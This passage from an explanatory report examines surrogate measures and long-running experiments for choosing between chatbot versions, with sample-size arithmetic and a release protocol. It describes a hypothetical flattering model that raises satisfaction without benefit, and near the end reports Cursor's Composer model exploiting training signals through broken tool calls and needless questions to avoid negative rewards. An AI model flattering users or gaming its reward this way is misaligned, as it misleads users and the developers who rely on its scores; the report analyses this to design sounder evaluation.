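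This was a fairly favourable case because the late outcome, average employment over all nine years, included the six quarters that served as surrogates. Those quarters alone contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. The method also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the researchers dropped the surrogacy condition and kept the other two, the data from six quarters were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

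Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), one month of data was enough for a surrogate index to produce estimates indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. But Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. One reason is that people with more free time use a service more both this week and next year. A change that raises this week's use doesn't give them more free time, so a regression on past users will exaggerate its lasting effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

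### How flattery breaks the condition

Suppose a developer knows from past data that 80% of users who are satisfied with an answer benefit from it a month later, compared with 50% of those who are dissatisfied. A plain version of the model satisfies 60% of users. A flattering version satisfies 70%, because praise wins over some users who would otherwise have been dissatisfied, but it gives everyone the same advice. (These numbers are invented.)

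| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60% | 70% |
| Users predicted to benefit | 68% | 71% |
| Users who actually benefit | 68% | 68% |

The surrogate index predicts a gain of 3 points, but the true effect is zero because flattery raised satisfaction without improving the outcome that satisfaction normally predicts. If flattery also led some users into a bad decision, the true effect would be negative, but the index would still predict a gain.

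The developer can detect this if it measures the late outcome at least once. Among satisfied users, 80% benefit with the plain version but only 76% with the flattering one. If the surrogacy condition held, the two figures would be equal. Athey and colleagues ran a similar test on the Riverside data. When the surrogates covered one quarter, employment was still 5.2 points higher for people in the programme than for others with the same early results, so the condition clearly failed. When the surrogates covered six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

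Adding other early measures can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Clicks alone would then be a poor surrogate for purchases, but the time people spend on the seller's website would show their lack of interest. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be checking whether the answer was accurate or whether the user had to ask about the same problem again.

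### A protocol for choosing between versions

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods and findings above, not a procedure that any of these companies has published.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before the test, write down the late outcome, when to measure it, how much worse a version may be and which result will block its release.
2. **Shortlist on accuracy.** Test every variant on questions with known answers, including questions in which the user states a false belief or pushes back. Drop the variants that fail, however much people like them.
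3. **Assign users at random.** Give each finalist to one group and keep another group on the current version over the same weeks.
4. **Measure outcomes after two to four weeks.** Use records that exist for everyone where possible, such as refunds or reverted code. Otherwise, ask users what they did and how it turned out. Count everyone assigned to a version, including those who stopped using it.
5. **Use quick ratings last.** Let them decide only among versions that have passed the accuracy tests and the late outcome.
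6. **Keep a holdout group after release.** Leave a small random group on the old version for several more months, to catch effects that build slowly.

Developers can get real hindsight ratings instead of simulated ones by asking people after they have acted on the advice. The follow-up studies of chatbot users show that many people will answer if researchers pay them.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, already combines accuracy tests with live experiments. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes testing models first on tasks from the company's own engineering work, then in controlled experiments on users. The live experiments catch cases in which an automated grader approves a model's output but developers find it worse to work with.

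Two to four weeks is a compromise. According to the workshop participants, a change in social media ranking takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily use. If the effect grows along a curve like Google's, a test would measure about 28% of the long-run effect after two weeks and 48% after four. The outcome of a purchase or a job application may be clear by then, but growing dependence on a chatbot may not be, so the holdout group has to continue after release.

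### How many users the test needs

Suppose that three weeks after getting advice from the current version, 20% of users report that it turned out badly. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 21%, at the usual 5% significance level. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users in each group as

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. Here n is 16 × 0.16 / 0.0001, or 25,600 users per group. Three finalists and the current version would need about 102,000 users in all. If only one user in ten answers the follow-up question, the developer has to assign just over a million, and the answers could still be biased if different kinds of people reply in each group.

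Larger differences require far fewer users to detect. Detecting an increase from 20% to 25% takes only about 1,000 users per group, so a small developer could still catch a serious problem. Its blocking rule should account for the smaller problems it could not detect.

Requiring evidence that a new version isn't much worse than the current one is safer than blocking only versions that do significantly worse. For example, a developer could release a version only if the 95% interval rules out an increase in bad outcomes of one percentage point or more. Under the weaker rule, a version that raises bad outcomes from 20% to 21% would pass a test with 1,000 users per group about 92% of the time, so that rule favours developers who run small tests.

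With 25,600 users per group, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. A version with 0.2 points more bad outcomes in the test would pass, because its interval ends at 0.9. One with 0.5 points more would fail, because its interval extends to 1.2, even though the increase isn't statistically significant. Under this stricter rule, about one in five versions that are exactly as good as the current one would fail by chance. Reducing that to one in twenty takes about 42,000 users per group.

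### What the protocol costs

The most obvious drawback of a long experiment is the time it takes. Claude Opus 5 reached Arena's leaderboard in late July 2026, and by 8 October Arena was reporting results for Opus 5.5. A four-week test would take up more than a third of that interval. If the new version is better, everyone outside the test also has to wait for it.

A developer in a hurry could release a version after the accuracy tests and a short trial, keep a holdout group on the old version, and withdraw the new one if the later outcomes are bad. This avoids the delay but exposes far more people to a possible mistake. It is easier to justify for a change in tone than for a model that people consult about their health.

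Some results will arrive when the developer is about to replace the model. They are still useful because they show whether the developer's quick measures predicted the late outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are worth running for this reason. Learning a surrogate index purely from experiments requires at least one long experiment for each early measure in the index. A developer that completes one a quarter would need at least 15 months to learn an index with five measures. By then the models may have changed enough to make the oldest experiments misleading, since surrogates tend to work only for the kinds of changes they were learned from.

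The test also gives some people a worse version. If a finalist raises bad outcomes by one percentage point, it will harm about 256 of its 25,600 test users. Releasing it to 10 million people without a test would harm about 100,000. This is a reason to test, but it leaves open what the developer owes the 256. The developer should tell users about the experiment and stop it early if serious harm appears. Members of the holdout group, who stay on an old model, may miss months of improvements. The developer has to keep that model running for them, and should move them to the new model if it fixes a dangerous fault.

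To measure outcomes later, a developer has to record which version each user received, and perhaps what they asked about. For many purposes, it can store only the version, the general topic and a yes-or-no answer to the follow-up question, then delete the link to the user's account. Questions about health or relationships are sensitive even in this form, so users need to be able to refuse.

Developers can also game late outcomes. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but may no longer predict activity on day 60. A chatbot developer could do something similar by having the model ask users to report back on how well its advice worked. Users who liked the model might also remember mediocre advice as good. An outcome that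 other people or records can confirm, such as a refund, is harder to influence. Keeping the late outcome out of training also preserves it as an independent check.

### What AI developers measured in 2025 and 2026

No AI developer appears to have published a long-running holdout experiment on a model version in these two years, though developers may run them privately, as online platforms often do. The workshop's examples come mostly from search, social media, streaming and travel. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as a case where a similar problem may exist.

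Three months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was working on better measures of lasting benefit to users, so that it would not rely only on whether they liked an answer at first. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Return visits alone can't show lasting benefit, so OpenAI would need another measure.

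In March 2026, OpenAI announced tools for studying how AI affects learning. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) covers a learner's progress over time as well as performance on a final exam. The tools track persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). They could supply late outcomes for the protocol if OpenAI randomly assigned learners to different versions of ChatGPT.

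Cursor comes closer to using delayed measures to choose between versions. In live tests, it tracks how much of an agent's code is still in the user's project after a fixed time, and has a language model judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. In one test, using a more expensive model to summarise earlier work made a negligible difference to quality, so the company dropped the idea.

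Cursor also trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can produce a new checkpoint about every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit the training signals by making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits, according to a summary on daily.dev. An agent that makes fewer edits gives users fewer to reject, so putting off edits could improve its score if only the rate at which edits stay is measured. Counting every request, including those that produced no edit, would remove that advantage.

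A developer with a new checkpoint every five hours would have more than 130 in four weeks, so it can't wait for late outcomes on each one. It could keep a random group of users on one checkpoint for a month while everyone else received the updates. Comparing the two groups would show whether a month of training on quick reactions had left users with better code, though not which updates helped or did harm.
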